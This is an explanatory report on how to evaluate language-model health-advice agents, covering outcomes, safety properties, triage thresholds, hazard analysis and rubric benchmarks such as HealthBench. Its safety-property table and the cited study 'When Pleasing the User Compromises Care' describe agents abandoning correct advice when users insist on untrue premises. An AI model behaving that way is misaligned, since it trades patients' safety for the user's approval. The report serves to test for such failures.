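# Evaluating health-advice agents built on language models: outcomes, safety and testing in use

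## What a health-advice agent is, and why testing its model is not enough

A health-advice agent is a system, built on a language model, that tells patients, the public or clinicians what a symptom may mean and what to do about it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to whatever a user types. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known service built on one. Evaluating a health-advice agent means finding out whether the people who use it end up healthier or sicker than they would have been without it.

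Developers and researchers often test only the language model, giving it exam questions or short written cases and counting the good answers. Even if the model does very well on such a test, the service built around it can still give bad advice, and users can misread or ignore good advice.

### The parts of an agent

The underlying model is the language model inside the agent, tested without the other parts that developers add. Instructions are text that the developer sends to the model before the user's message, such as a direction to ask about warning signs before suggesting a cause. Retrieved sources are guidelines or web pages that the agent looks up and adds to the model's input. Patient records supply diagnoses, medicines and test results. Tools let the model take actions such as running a search or booking an appointment. Safeguards check messages to and from the model and may, for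 example, display an emergency number. The interface is what the user sees or hears, including how much of a reply fits on a phone screen without scrolling.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI opened to a waiting list in January 2026, has most of these. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, upload files, search the web, and add custom instructions. The service kept a separate memory of health chats. OpenAI evaluated the model behind it with HealthBench, which scores a model's responses against criteria that physicians wrote.

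Any of these parts can make the advice worse even if the model is unchanged. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), on the wider release in July, contains examples. A connected record may still list a medicine that the patient has stopped taking. Users on the free plan got a model called GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so two people asking the same question in the same product could be using different agents. Among early testers, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the dedicated health space. In the January design, the agent had no access in those conversations to the files and memories stored in that space. Testing only the health space would have missed most of the health advice those testers received. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission.

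OpenAI separately tested its models and the product that people use. It reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a harder version of HealthBench, and that physicians "extensively tested" the product with connected health data before release. The announcement gives no figures for the product test.

### Who asks, and in what situation

Five companies launched health products within about ten weeks in early 2026. *The health AI agent rush*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists ChatGPT Health on 7 January, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, Amazon's Health AI on 22 January (at first for members of its One Medical service), Microsoft's Copilot Health on 12 March and Perplexity Health on 19 March. ChatGPT Health began rolling out to adults across the United States on 23 July, on the web and iPhones. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health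 To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to more platforms in November. That month, Apple instead launched its health chatbot as a research study with the clinical AI company OpenEvidence. The study's topics include what drives consumers' trust and how good the responses are, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*.

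OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions in January, and over 300 million in July. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* reports that the company's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center, 34% said they ever used chatbots for health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The share of adults who said they used chatbots for health at least monthly rose from 17% in an earlier KFF poll to 29% in the 2026 poll that Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* describes.

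The most important figure for safety is the share of adults who use AI to help decide whether to see a doctor at all, which is about one in six (16% in KFF's poll, 15% in Pew's). Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* contains much the same warning. The polls cover every kind of chatbot, so they do not show how people use those two products, but I expect the same habits there.

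The situations in which people use health-advice agents differ mainly in who can catch a mistake. When a member of the public consults a chatbot alone, nobody else is there to catch one. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so a large minority did not. When a patient asks before a visit, the clinician can correct the advice, but it may already have changed what the patient mentions or asks for. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients through four weeks of diaries and found that they used language models to negotiate decisions with their clinicians as well as to look things up.

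In the third situation, a clinician receives the agent's suggestions and decides what to do with them. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI, for keeping up with research and for record keeping. Those uses are different from taking advice about a particular patient. Patients often don't know whether AI was used in their care. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 16% of adults said that a provider had used it and 46% were unsure. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment.

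### From a description to a change in health

Advice affects health only through a chain of events: the user describes the problem, the agent asks questions and gives advice, the user understands the advice and acts on it, care follows, and the user's health changes. An invented case shows how much of this chain a test of the model leaves out.

A test author writes a vignette, a short written patient case, about a 58-year-old man with diabetes who has had pressure in his chest for forty minutes. The pressure spreads to his left arm, and he is sweating. The underlying model replies that this may be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance, which earns full marks. In actual use, the man would have to describe his symptoms to the agent himself, on his phone.

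The man types that he has indigestion and asks what he can take for it. He does not mention his sore arm because he thinks he strained it in the garden. The vignette's author had already decided which facts mattered, but the man does not know that he needs to decide this himself.

The agent could still get the missing fact by asking whether the pain spreads. But suppose it instead finds an old prescription for reflux tablets in his records, treats that as evidence of indigestion, and recommends an antacid. The model may be able to interpret spreading pain correctly, but the agent never asked about it.

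Suppose it does ask, and he answers. The reply opens with three paragraphs on reflux and advises calling an ambulance only in the fourth. He reads the top of the screen and concludes that he has reflux. A clinician scoring the full text would still find the right disposition, which is the recommended next step, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

Even a man who understands the advice may not follow it. He may worry about the bill, or not want to wake his wife, and decide to see how he feels in the morning. Among people in KFF's survey who used AI for health questions, 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider.

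If he does set out, the agent may have sent him to a walk-in clinic that closed at eight, or to one that cannot treat a heart attack. If he reaches the right hospital in time, the effect on his health depends on what was wrong and on what he would have done anyway. Prompt treatment may save his life if he is having a heart attack, but if he has only strained a muscle, he spends a night having tests he did not need. If his wife would have driven him to hospital regardless, the agent made no difference to his health.

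*The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) supports the claim in its title with an Oxford-led trial of 1,298 British adults. The agent's judgement cannot be assumed to be sound either. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a study that found significant limitations in ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency, even when clinicians had written the cases.

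Losses along the chain multiply. Take an invented chat service, the example service, with 100,000 conversations a month, of which 1%, or 1,000, are emergencies. Say that the user gets the decisive facts across in 80% of emergencies, that the agent then gives the right advice in 95%, that the user understands it in 90% of those cases and acts on it in 85% of the cases that remain. Then

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.58,

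so about 581 of the 1,000 people get the right advice and follow it. A better model that raises 95% to 99% adds about 24 people. Better questioning that raises the first figure from 80% to 95% adds about 109. The percentages are made up, and real ones would vary with the illness and the user, but a team that measures only the model cannot know which of the two improvements to work on.

### The statistics that the tests rely on

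In a hypothetical test of 100 vignettes, 20 describe emergencies. The agent recommends an ambulance in 18 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of emergencies it recognises, is 90%. The two misses are under-triage, which means advice less urgent than the case needs. The agent correctly does not recommend an ambulance in 72 of the other 80 cases, so its specificity, the share of non-emergencies it recognises, is also 90%. The remaining eight are over-triage, which means advice more urgent than the case needs.

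In the example service, those two figures lead to far more false alarms than missed emergencies, even though they look equally good. The agent catches 900 of the 1,000 emergencies and misses 100, but it raises 9,900 false alarms in the other 99,000 conversations. Only about one in twelve of the people it tells to call an ambulance needs one, because emergencies are much rarer in the service than in the test.

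A confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of cases or people could have moved a result. Researchers usually give a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. For 18 emergencies out of 20, the interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%, which is too wide to support much of a safety claim. For 180 out of 200, it runs from about 85% to 93%. Pew's survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of 1.8 percentage points either way, and KFF's smaller survey has a margin of 3. The interval accounts only for chance. If every vignette is unrealistically clear, adding more of them narrows the interval without showing how the agent handles realistic cases.

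To find out whether an agent has any effect, researchers need a control group of similar people who go without it or use whatever they normally would. KFF's figure of 58% who went on to see a provider can't show whether AI made people more or less likely to go, because we don't know how many people would have gone without it.

Comparing users with non-users does not solve this, because the two groups already differ in other ways. In Pew's survey, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with no more than a high-school education. The figures were 48% for upper-income adults and 28% for lower-income adults. If users turned out healthier, their income and education might explain it. Randomisation addresses this by assigning the agent by chance. In a large enough trial, the groups are then similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody measured.

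Trials often report their result as an odds ratio. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with the agent choose the right disposition, and 50 of 100 in the control group do. The odds of choosing correctly are 60 to 40, or 1.5, with the agent and 50 to 50, or 1, without it, so the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The share of people choosing correctly rose from 50% to 60%, a relative increase of 20%, but readers can easily mistake the odds ratio of 1.5 for a 50% increase. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.86 to 2.6. Because it includes 1, a trial of this size could not rule out that the agent made no difference or did slight harm.

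### The sequence of tests

Before testing begins, a team decides which outcomes matter and how much harm would make it stop. It starts with cheap tests that put nobody at risk and moves on to slower ones that involve real patients. Each test covers more of the steps between the model's output and the patient's health than the one before.

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Written answers, scored against clinicians' judgement | Is the advice sound when the facts are on the page? |
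| Written cases on urgency | Does the agent choose the right disposition, and in which direction does it err? |
| Misleading, hostile and distressed messages | Does the advice stay safe when the user's message is false, manipulative or desperate? |
| Conversations with simulated patients, actors and members of the public | Does the agent draw out the facts, and does the person come away with the right plan? |
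| First use with real patients under supervision | What goes wrong in real conversations, and can a clinician step in before it does harm? |
| Randomised trials | Are patients with the agent better off than patients without it? |
| Monitoring after release | Does the agent still perform as it did in testing, and which rare harms appear only among many users? |

Teams decide whether to release the agent after the trials and before monitoring begins, using the evidence from all the earlier stages. They also have to repeat earlier stages when the agent changes. Between January and July 2026, for example, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT Health used people's records, opened it to many more people and moved it to newer models. A randomised trial can take longer than that, so by the time its results are available, people may be using a different agent from the one it tested.

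## Choosing outcomes, safety properties and limits before testing

Before testing an agent, a team writes an evaluation plan that names the outcomes the team will measure, the failures it will not accept, and the alternative it will compare the agent with. A team that decides these after seeing the results can choose whichever outcome makes the agent look best. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises departments to consult evaluation specialists as early as possible when designing a system.

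### Outcomes at four levels

An agent can affect what people read, what they decide, what care they use and how their health turns out. Later outcomes matter more to patients but take longer to measure.

| Level | Example of a measure | What a good result shows | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advice | Share of written cases in which the agent recommends the right disposition | The advice is sound when the agent has the facts | Hours with automatic scoring, weeks with clinicians |
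| The user's decision | Share of people who choose the right disposition after using the agent | People get the facts across and understand the reply | Days to weeks |
| Use of care | Emergency visits, appointments and delays over the next month | People act on the advice | Weeks to months |
| Health | Recovery, complications, deaths, anxiety and cost | People are better off than they would have been otherwise | Weeks for an infection, years for a missed cancer |

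A good result at one level of testing does not guarantee a good result at the next. In the Oxford-led trial of British adults, the language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. People using those models did so in about 35% of cases, and people using search tools in more than 40%, as Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports. The choice of measure also matters within a level. The models alone recommended the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so a plan that measured only whether they named a relevant condition would have missed most of their errors.

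Use of care is hard to interpret without knowing who needed it. *SymptomAI* (2026) cites a finding by Heumann and Steinhubl that when searches for a symptom rise, outpatient visits for the same problem fall. This could mean that people are dealing with minor complaints at home, which saves time, or that people with serious illnesses are not seeking care. An evaluation plan therefore needs clinicians to review a sample of cases and count needed and unneeded visits separately.

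Process measures describe the care itself, such as the quality of a treatment plan, rather than what happens to the patient, yet teams are often tempted to measure nothing else. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* argues that hospitals spent decades learning that a better process need not mean better care. It cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the documentation of treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure.

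Some health outcomes may also be missing from hospital records. An agent that mentions cancer in every reply about headaches may frighten thousands of people without changing any diagnoses. A team can measure users' anxiety with a short questionnaire before the conversation and again a week later. It can also ask users what they spent on fares and fees and how much pay they lost.

The main obstacle to measuring health is the number of people needed. If 3% of people with emergencies die without the agent and 2% die with it, a trial needs roughly 3,800 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The example service sees 1,000 emergencies a month, so it would have to enrol every one for nearly eight months. Most plans therefore use the user's decision as the main result of early studies and leave health for a trial. Each trial also needs a primary outcome, which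 is the one result the team chooses in advance to judge the trial by.

Outside medicine, the Center for Global Development published a playbook in April 2026 that also has four levels: the model, the product, the user and the impact. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* uses the same levels and advises funders not to ask for impact studies too early. That advice applies to health too. The product level, which concerns whether a product engages and retains users, does not apply as well, because a health agent may succeed most when someone closes the app and goes straight to hospital.

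### Safety properties that a test can fail

To test whether an agent is safe, a team has to break safety into properties and define exactly what would count as a failure of each.

| Property | The agent fails if |
|---|---|
| Escalates emergencies | it does not clearly tell the user to get emergency care now, in a case that every reviewing clinician rated an emergency |
| Omits nothing vital | its advice lacks a step that clinicians listed beforehand as essential, such as a crisis line for a suicidal user |
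| Asks when information is missing | it recommends a disposition without asking for a fact that could change it |
| States uncertainty | it presents one cause as settled when the facts fit several |
| Stays within its scope | it gives a definite diagnosis, or tells the user to stop a prescribed medicine without checking with the prescriber |
| Gives the same advice for the same case | the disposition changes when a tester repeats the case or rewords it without changing the relevant facts |
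| Resists false premises | it abandons correct advice because the user insists on something untrue |
| Protects records | it reveals to one account a fact that testers planted in another, or sends a record to a tool that does not need it |
| Serves groups equally well | the disposition changes with a detail that has no medical bearing, such as a name, or one group's error rate exceeds another's by more than the plan allows |

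Scorers can still disagree when they apply these definitions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who types only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 advised the user to sit down and sip water, then listed many signs that call for an ambulance, and asked questions only at the end. A lenient scorer could find the right action somewhere in that reply, whatever the right action was. Hua and colleagues therefore score each reply on the one action it tells the user to take now. Where the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so. The researchers had instructed the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The instruction to be action-oriented may have discouraged questions, but few patients would write a better prompt.

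A plan also has to define what counts as asking about a symptom. The scoring instructions in *When Patients Cut In* (2026) do not count it as asking if an agent assumes a symptom is absent and mentions this in its closing summary, even if the patient agrees with the summary. This rule is sensible because a tired or frightened patient may agree with a summary that is wrong.

Uncertainty is easier to test if the agent gives probabilities. If the agent is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% chance of being an emergency will turn out to be emergencies. For replies without probabilities, clinicians can check whether the agent names the other likely causes and the changes that should make the user seek help.

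To define scope, *PatientAgentBench*, an Amazon benchmark (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes general health education, judgement about a particular patient, and definitive diagnosis. Under this scheme, education is safe for any user, judgement needs professional oversight, and diagnosis belongs to clinicians. The middle category will cause most disputes, since almost any useful answer about someone's own symptoms involves some judgement. An evaluation plan should settle those disputes with written examples before scoring starts.

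*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the same advice when the same case is described differently. For each of 100 cases, specialists chose ten changes to the description that left the right recommendations the same. Every model did worse on the altered cases. In the same study, more than 80% of the errors that could have caused severe harm were omissions, such as leaving out a vital test. Omission therefore needs its own line in the table, because a test that looks only for dangerous statements would miss most of these errors.

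To test how an agent handles a false premise, a tester needs to know what the agent would have advised without pressure from the user. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a test in which a caregiver favours an inferior treatment, and the judge also sees the agent's separate reply to a neutral version of the request. The judge scores the plan as it stands after the latest reply, so earlier advice still counts unless the agent has withdrawn it.

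An agent should serve all patients equally but adapt its advice when a personal detail matters medically. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for most healthy adults but serious risk for someone with an eating disorder. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.7 million model outputs that found a failure of equal service, in which changing only the patient's identity changed the recommendations on triage, tests and referrals. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also scored 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, first in isolation and then with what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that looked safe in isolation were unsafe for the person asking. A language model did the scoring, so these results are estimates of risk rather than counts of injuries.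 Even so, scorers need to see what the agent knew about the user. This need conflicts with protecting records, because the more an agent remembers, the more it can leak.

### Setting the limits

Each property needs a limit, and the limits have to apply separately. PatientAgentBench shows what can happen if they don't. It scores conversations from 1 to 5 on six dimensions and combines them into a weighted average, with weights of 2.0 for clinical safety, 1.4 for triage and 4.9 for the other four together. Imagine a conversation in which the agent misses an emergency, scoring 1 on both safety and triage, but is otherwise excellent and scores 5 on everything else. Its average is

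(2.0 × 1 + 1.4 × 1 + 4.9 × 5) / 8.3 = 3.4,

which is above the 3 that counts as adequate on any single dimension. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the average "is not a safety gate" and that users of the benchmark should inspect each dimension. Within the safety dimension, they made some failures, such as missing emergency symptoms or inventing patient data, force the lowest score regardless of anything else the agent did well.

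A limit also determines how many test cases the team needs. Suppose the plan allows the agent to miss at most 1% of clear emergencies. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of handling 300 such cases without a miss. So the team needs about 300 clear emergencies, with no misses, to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

Some limits should also be stop rules, which are conditions set in advance for halting a conversation, a study or the whole service. One reasonable rule is to pause a study as soon as the agent tells anyone with a clear emergency to stay at home. The team should name the person who can order the pause beforehand, because that is hard to settle once a problem has occurred.

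### Hazard analysis

The properties cover failures that the team has already thought of. To look for others, the team can do a hazard analysis, going through each step from the user's first message to the final outcome and asking what could go wrong, who would be hurt, and who might notice in time. One common form is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). As *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* describes it, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to catch before it does harm, then multiplies the scores to rank the hazards.

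Frequency is the hardest of these to judge before release. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* rates chatbot errors on severity alone. But a team can at least turn its test results into monthly counts. If the example service's agent under-triages 10% of its 1,000 monthly emergencies, it misses 100. If it over-triages 5% of the other 99,000 conversations, it tells 4,950 people to go to hospital needlessly. The scores in this table and the estimate in its last row are invented.

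| Hazard in the example service | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of catching it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent advises a person with an emergency to stay at home | 10: possible death | 5: 100 a month | 9: the user may be alone | 450 |
| The agent sends a person with a minor complaint to hospital | 3: a lost night and a bill | 9: 4,950 a month | 4: hospital staff will notice, but only after the journey | 108 |
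| The agent recommends ibuprofen because the record lacks a new blood thinner | 8: serious bleeding | 4: 20 a month | 7: a pharmacist might ask | 224 |

The products help teams decide what to work on first, but they can rank a deadly hazard too low. Suppose new safeguards cut the likelihood score for a missed emergency from 5 to 2 and the score for difficulty of catching it from 9 to 5. The product falls to 100, below the 108 for a needless hospital visit, even though a missed emergency can still kill someone. Teams should review every hazard with a very high severity score, whatever its product.

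A different scoring system can also change the order. The risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* combines likelihood with consequence, and counts a harm as worse if it affects several patients. It does not score the chance of catching the error. On this matrix, missed emergencies that will probably kill more than one person rate 5, the maximum. Needless hospital visits rate 4, because inconvenience to many patients is certain. The bleeding hazard rates 3 if serious bleeds in several patients are possible but not expected, so needless visits move above it. The matrix classes any risk rated 4 or 5 as unacceptable until someone reduces it. Neither order is the correct one, and the disagreement is a reason to discuss the two hazards rather than rank them by formula.

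In England, the rules for health software require this work. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the software. According to the review, the standards do not adequately address artificial intelligence, but developers have still applied them to conversational agents. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) examines Dora, a voice agent that talks with patients, whose developer used failure mode and effects analysis to manage risks to patients' physical health and their data.

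### When should the agent send someone to hospital?

With 10% under-triage and 5% over-triage, the example service's agent gives 5,850 people emergency advice each month. It is right about 900 of them:

900 / (900 + 4,950) = 15%.

An agent can be wrong 85% of the time when it advises emergency care and still not be too cautious, if a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit.

Let p be the probability that a particular user has an emergency, c the cost of a needless escalation, and m the cost of a missed emergency. The costs can include suffering as well as money. If the agent escalates, it makes an error only if there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If it does not escalate, the expected cost is pm. Escalating is better when

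(1 − p)c < pm,

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + m).

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip, the agent should send in anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. That includes someone with a 98% chance of being fine. Under this rule, 15% of all the people sent in can still turn out to have emergencies, because they include clear emergencies as well as borderline cases.

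Evaluators can also use the rule to compare two agents. If one missed emergency counts as 50 needless trips, the example agent's 100 missed emergencies and 4,950 needless trips a month do as much harm as 9,950 needless trips (100 × 50 + 4,950). A more cautious version that misses only 50 emergencies avoids harm equal to 2,500 needless trips, so it is better as long as it adds fewer than 2,500 needless trips, which would raise over-triage from 5% to about 7.5%.

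Health chatbots differ widely in how they trade missed emergencies against unnecessary urgency. Nour and Weilnhammer (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that 97.1% of the chatbots' errors overstated the urgency, although the chatbots still under-triaged 8.1% of trials with cases that most clinicians rated as emergencies. In a published set of vignettes, ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other cases. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, examined whether the model behind ChatGPT Health, reportedly GPT-5-mini, lacked medical ability or used a bad threshold. They asked GPT-5-mini for the probability of an emergency in each case and, separately, for its recommendation.

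The probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. When the researchers told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. This suggests that the model's threshold for referral caused much of the problem, though it did not explain the whole gap. The finding may not apply to ChatGPT Health itself, because Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the service's instructions and safeguards.

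Yamin and colleagues also found that, with no instruction about m/c, different models behaved as though they had quite different values for it, and that the value changed with how much reasoning a model did. A developer that replaces the underlying model may therefore change the threshold without meaning to. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so an agent that escalates when its own estimate passes 2% may have a true threshold far from 2%. Yamin and colleagues suggest setting the cut-off using a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed.

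Someone still has to choose the ratio m/c. A parent with a feverish baby and the manager of a crowded emergency department may reasonably choose different values. The value of c also varies. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes, so the four-thousandth needless visit may do more harm than the first. Frequent false alarms could also teach users to ignore the agent. A plan should include the ratio, who chose it, and how the results change if the ratio is, for example, 20 or 100 instead of 50.

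### Which comparator?

Every limit so far is absolute, but whether an agent helps people depends on what they would have done without it. Researchers disagree about which alternative to compare it with, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the agent helps.

One reason to compare the agent with a doctor is that some people will use it instead of one. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls real-world triage the "litmus test" for these products, and thinks human clinicians still do it better. Comparison with a doctor is also the right way to test the claim that AI can replace doctors, which Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla have made in the medical journal JAMA. But a fair comparison has to give real doctors the same cases, since doctors make mistakes too. When Wu and colleagues tested 101 American generalist physicians on written requests for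 specialist advice, even those with AI assistance scored below many AI systems working alone. That result does not contradict Ranji, because writing a plan from a tidy summary is different from questioning a frightened patient.

Many users would not have seen a doctor that night, which weakens this comparator. The Oxford team instead told its control group to use any source they liked, and most used a search engine. This is usually the fairest test for a consumer product because it copies the choice people face at home. But about a third of American adults now use chatbots for health, so control groups free to use their usual sources will increasingly consult another chatbot. The evaluation team should record which sources people used.

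The argument for comparing the agent with no care at all is strongest where clinicians are scarce. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that in low- and middle-income countries, a chatbot's advice is more likely to replace professional care than to add to it. Wu and colleagues included a hypothetical option of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. But a doctor had already thought those cases worth sending to a specialist. For most colds and strains, doing nothing works well. It also carries no risk of taking the wrong drug, whereas ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials in a simulated-patient study that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite.

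The best comparison is with what the intended users would otherwise do, and a team can ask them this before the conversation starts. Suppose that 20% of the example service's users with emergencies would have called a doctor, 50% would have searched the web and 30% would have done nothing. Suppose these alternatives would have missed 5%, 25% and 40% of their emergencies, respectively. Without the agent, the 1,000 people would have had 10 + 125 + 120 = 255 missed emergencies. The agent reduces the total to 100, but among the 200 people who would have called a doctor, it doubles missed emergencies from 10 to 20. The plan should therefore report results separately for people who can reach a doctor, and the agent may need to send them to the doctor sooner.

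## Scoring written answers against clinicians' judgement

The cheapest way to test an agent's advice is to give the agent written questions and compare its answers with what clinicians would want. For years, developers used licensing-exam questions, often from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence became the first to answer all of them correctly, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

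An exam can't show which of the best models is better once they all score close to 100%. Exam questions are also a poor guide to the quality of advice, because they list the correct answer among the options. An agent asked about a rash has to write its own reply, which can name the right cream but leave out the warning sign that should send the person to hospital. Researchers therefore turned to open questions, which require a way to score free text.

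### How rubric scoring works

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies rubrics to 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional (*Medmarks*, 2026). Physicians from 60 countries, 262 in all, wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and an answer either meets it or does not (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A grader model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, decides whether each criterion is met. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the grader, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

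The score is

points earned / total positive points available.

Suppose a parent asks an agent what to do about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. The agent explains the danger well but then suggests watching the baby at home overnight, even though a fever at that age needs urgent medical assessment.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care now | 10 | No | 0 |
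| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Lists warning signs, such as poor feeding | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises against giving medicine without medical advice | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains how to recheck the temperature | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain words | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests waiting at home | −9 | Yes | −9 |

The positive criteria add up to 30 points, so the score is 11/30, or 37%. Without the negative criterion, advice that could kill the baby would score 20/30, or 67%. Rubric authors can subtract points only for mistakes they foresee.

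### What an average hides

If the agent scores 37% on one question and 95% on each of nine others, its average over the ten is 89%, which hides the low score.

A model with a lower average harm score can still have the worst score on a single scenario. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm an answer could do by leaving things out, from 0 to 4. On nine of its scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and Llama 4 averaged 2.2. But GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4 on one of the nine, while Llama 4 never scored above 3.

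One remedy is to give no credit for answers that fall below a threshold. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases, and an answer scores zero unless it meets at least ten. The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. The threshold penalises thin answers more than dangerous ones. All the criteria count equally, so an answer that misses only the one about calling an ambulance would still score 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious an error is.

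PhysicianBench, a test of agents that work in electronic health records, is stricter. An agent succeeds on a case only if it passes every checkpoint, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). That is too strict for health advice if "uses plain words" is one of the checkpoints. A team can instead mark a few criteria in each rubric as essential and report how often the agent misses any of them. HealthBench has a subset that suits this purpose. Several physicians validated its 34 criteria, which cover critical behaviours such as emergency referral.

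Averages also hide variation between attempts, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the agent answers the parent perfectly four times and gives the answer that scored 37% once. Its average is 87%, but one parent in five gets the dangerous advice. If the dangerous answer appears in only 5% of attempts, asking once has a 95% chance of missing it. Asking ten times gives a 40% chance of seeing it at least once, and asking 60 times a 95% chance. Teams should report the worst of several attempts beside the average. They need to use the same number of attempts for every agent, since more attempts usually produce a lower worst score.

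### Long answers and the physician baseline

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, covers questions from clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that physicians in 50 countries wrote. The tasks include advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research, and some are deliberately adversarial. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each task.

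Long answers have an advantage under rubric scoring, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and the formula deducts nothing for the extra reading time. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length, which can raise or lower them. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, which takes its figures from OpenAI's June 2026 report on a preview of GPT-5.6, lists a raw score of 55.6 on the original HealthBench and an adjusted score of 57.0. The answers averaged 1,764 characters, presumably short enough for the adjustment to raise the score. A team testing a consumer agent should look at both scores and at what a user sees before scrolling.

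OpenAI also had physicians write answers to the HealthBench Professional tasks. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 for the physicians' answers, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the product ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product's lead over the base model was more than twice the model's lead over the physicians, which suggests that the parts of an agent other than its model can matter a lot.

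Those figures do not show that the product gives better care than a doctor. Rubrics reward writing everything down, and doctors often leave out what a colleague would take for granted. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases, the answers met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had written. Scores also depend on working conditions. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, replies from doctors who had ample time and reference books scored higher than both doctors' ordinary online replies and the strongest model's. Evaluations that use a physician baseline therefore need to describe who the physicians were, how long they had and what they could look up.

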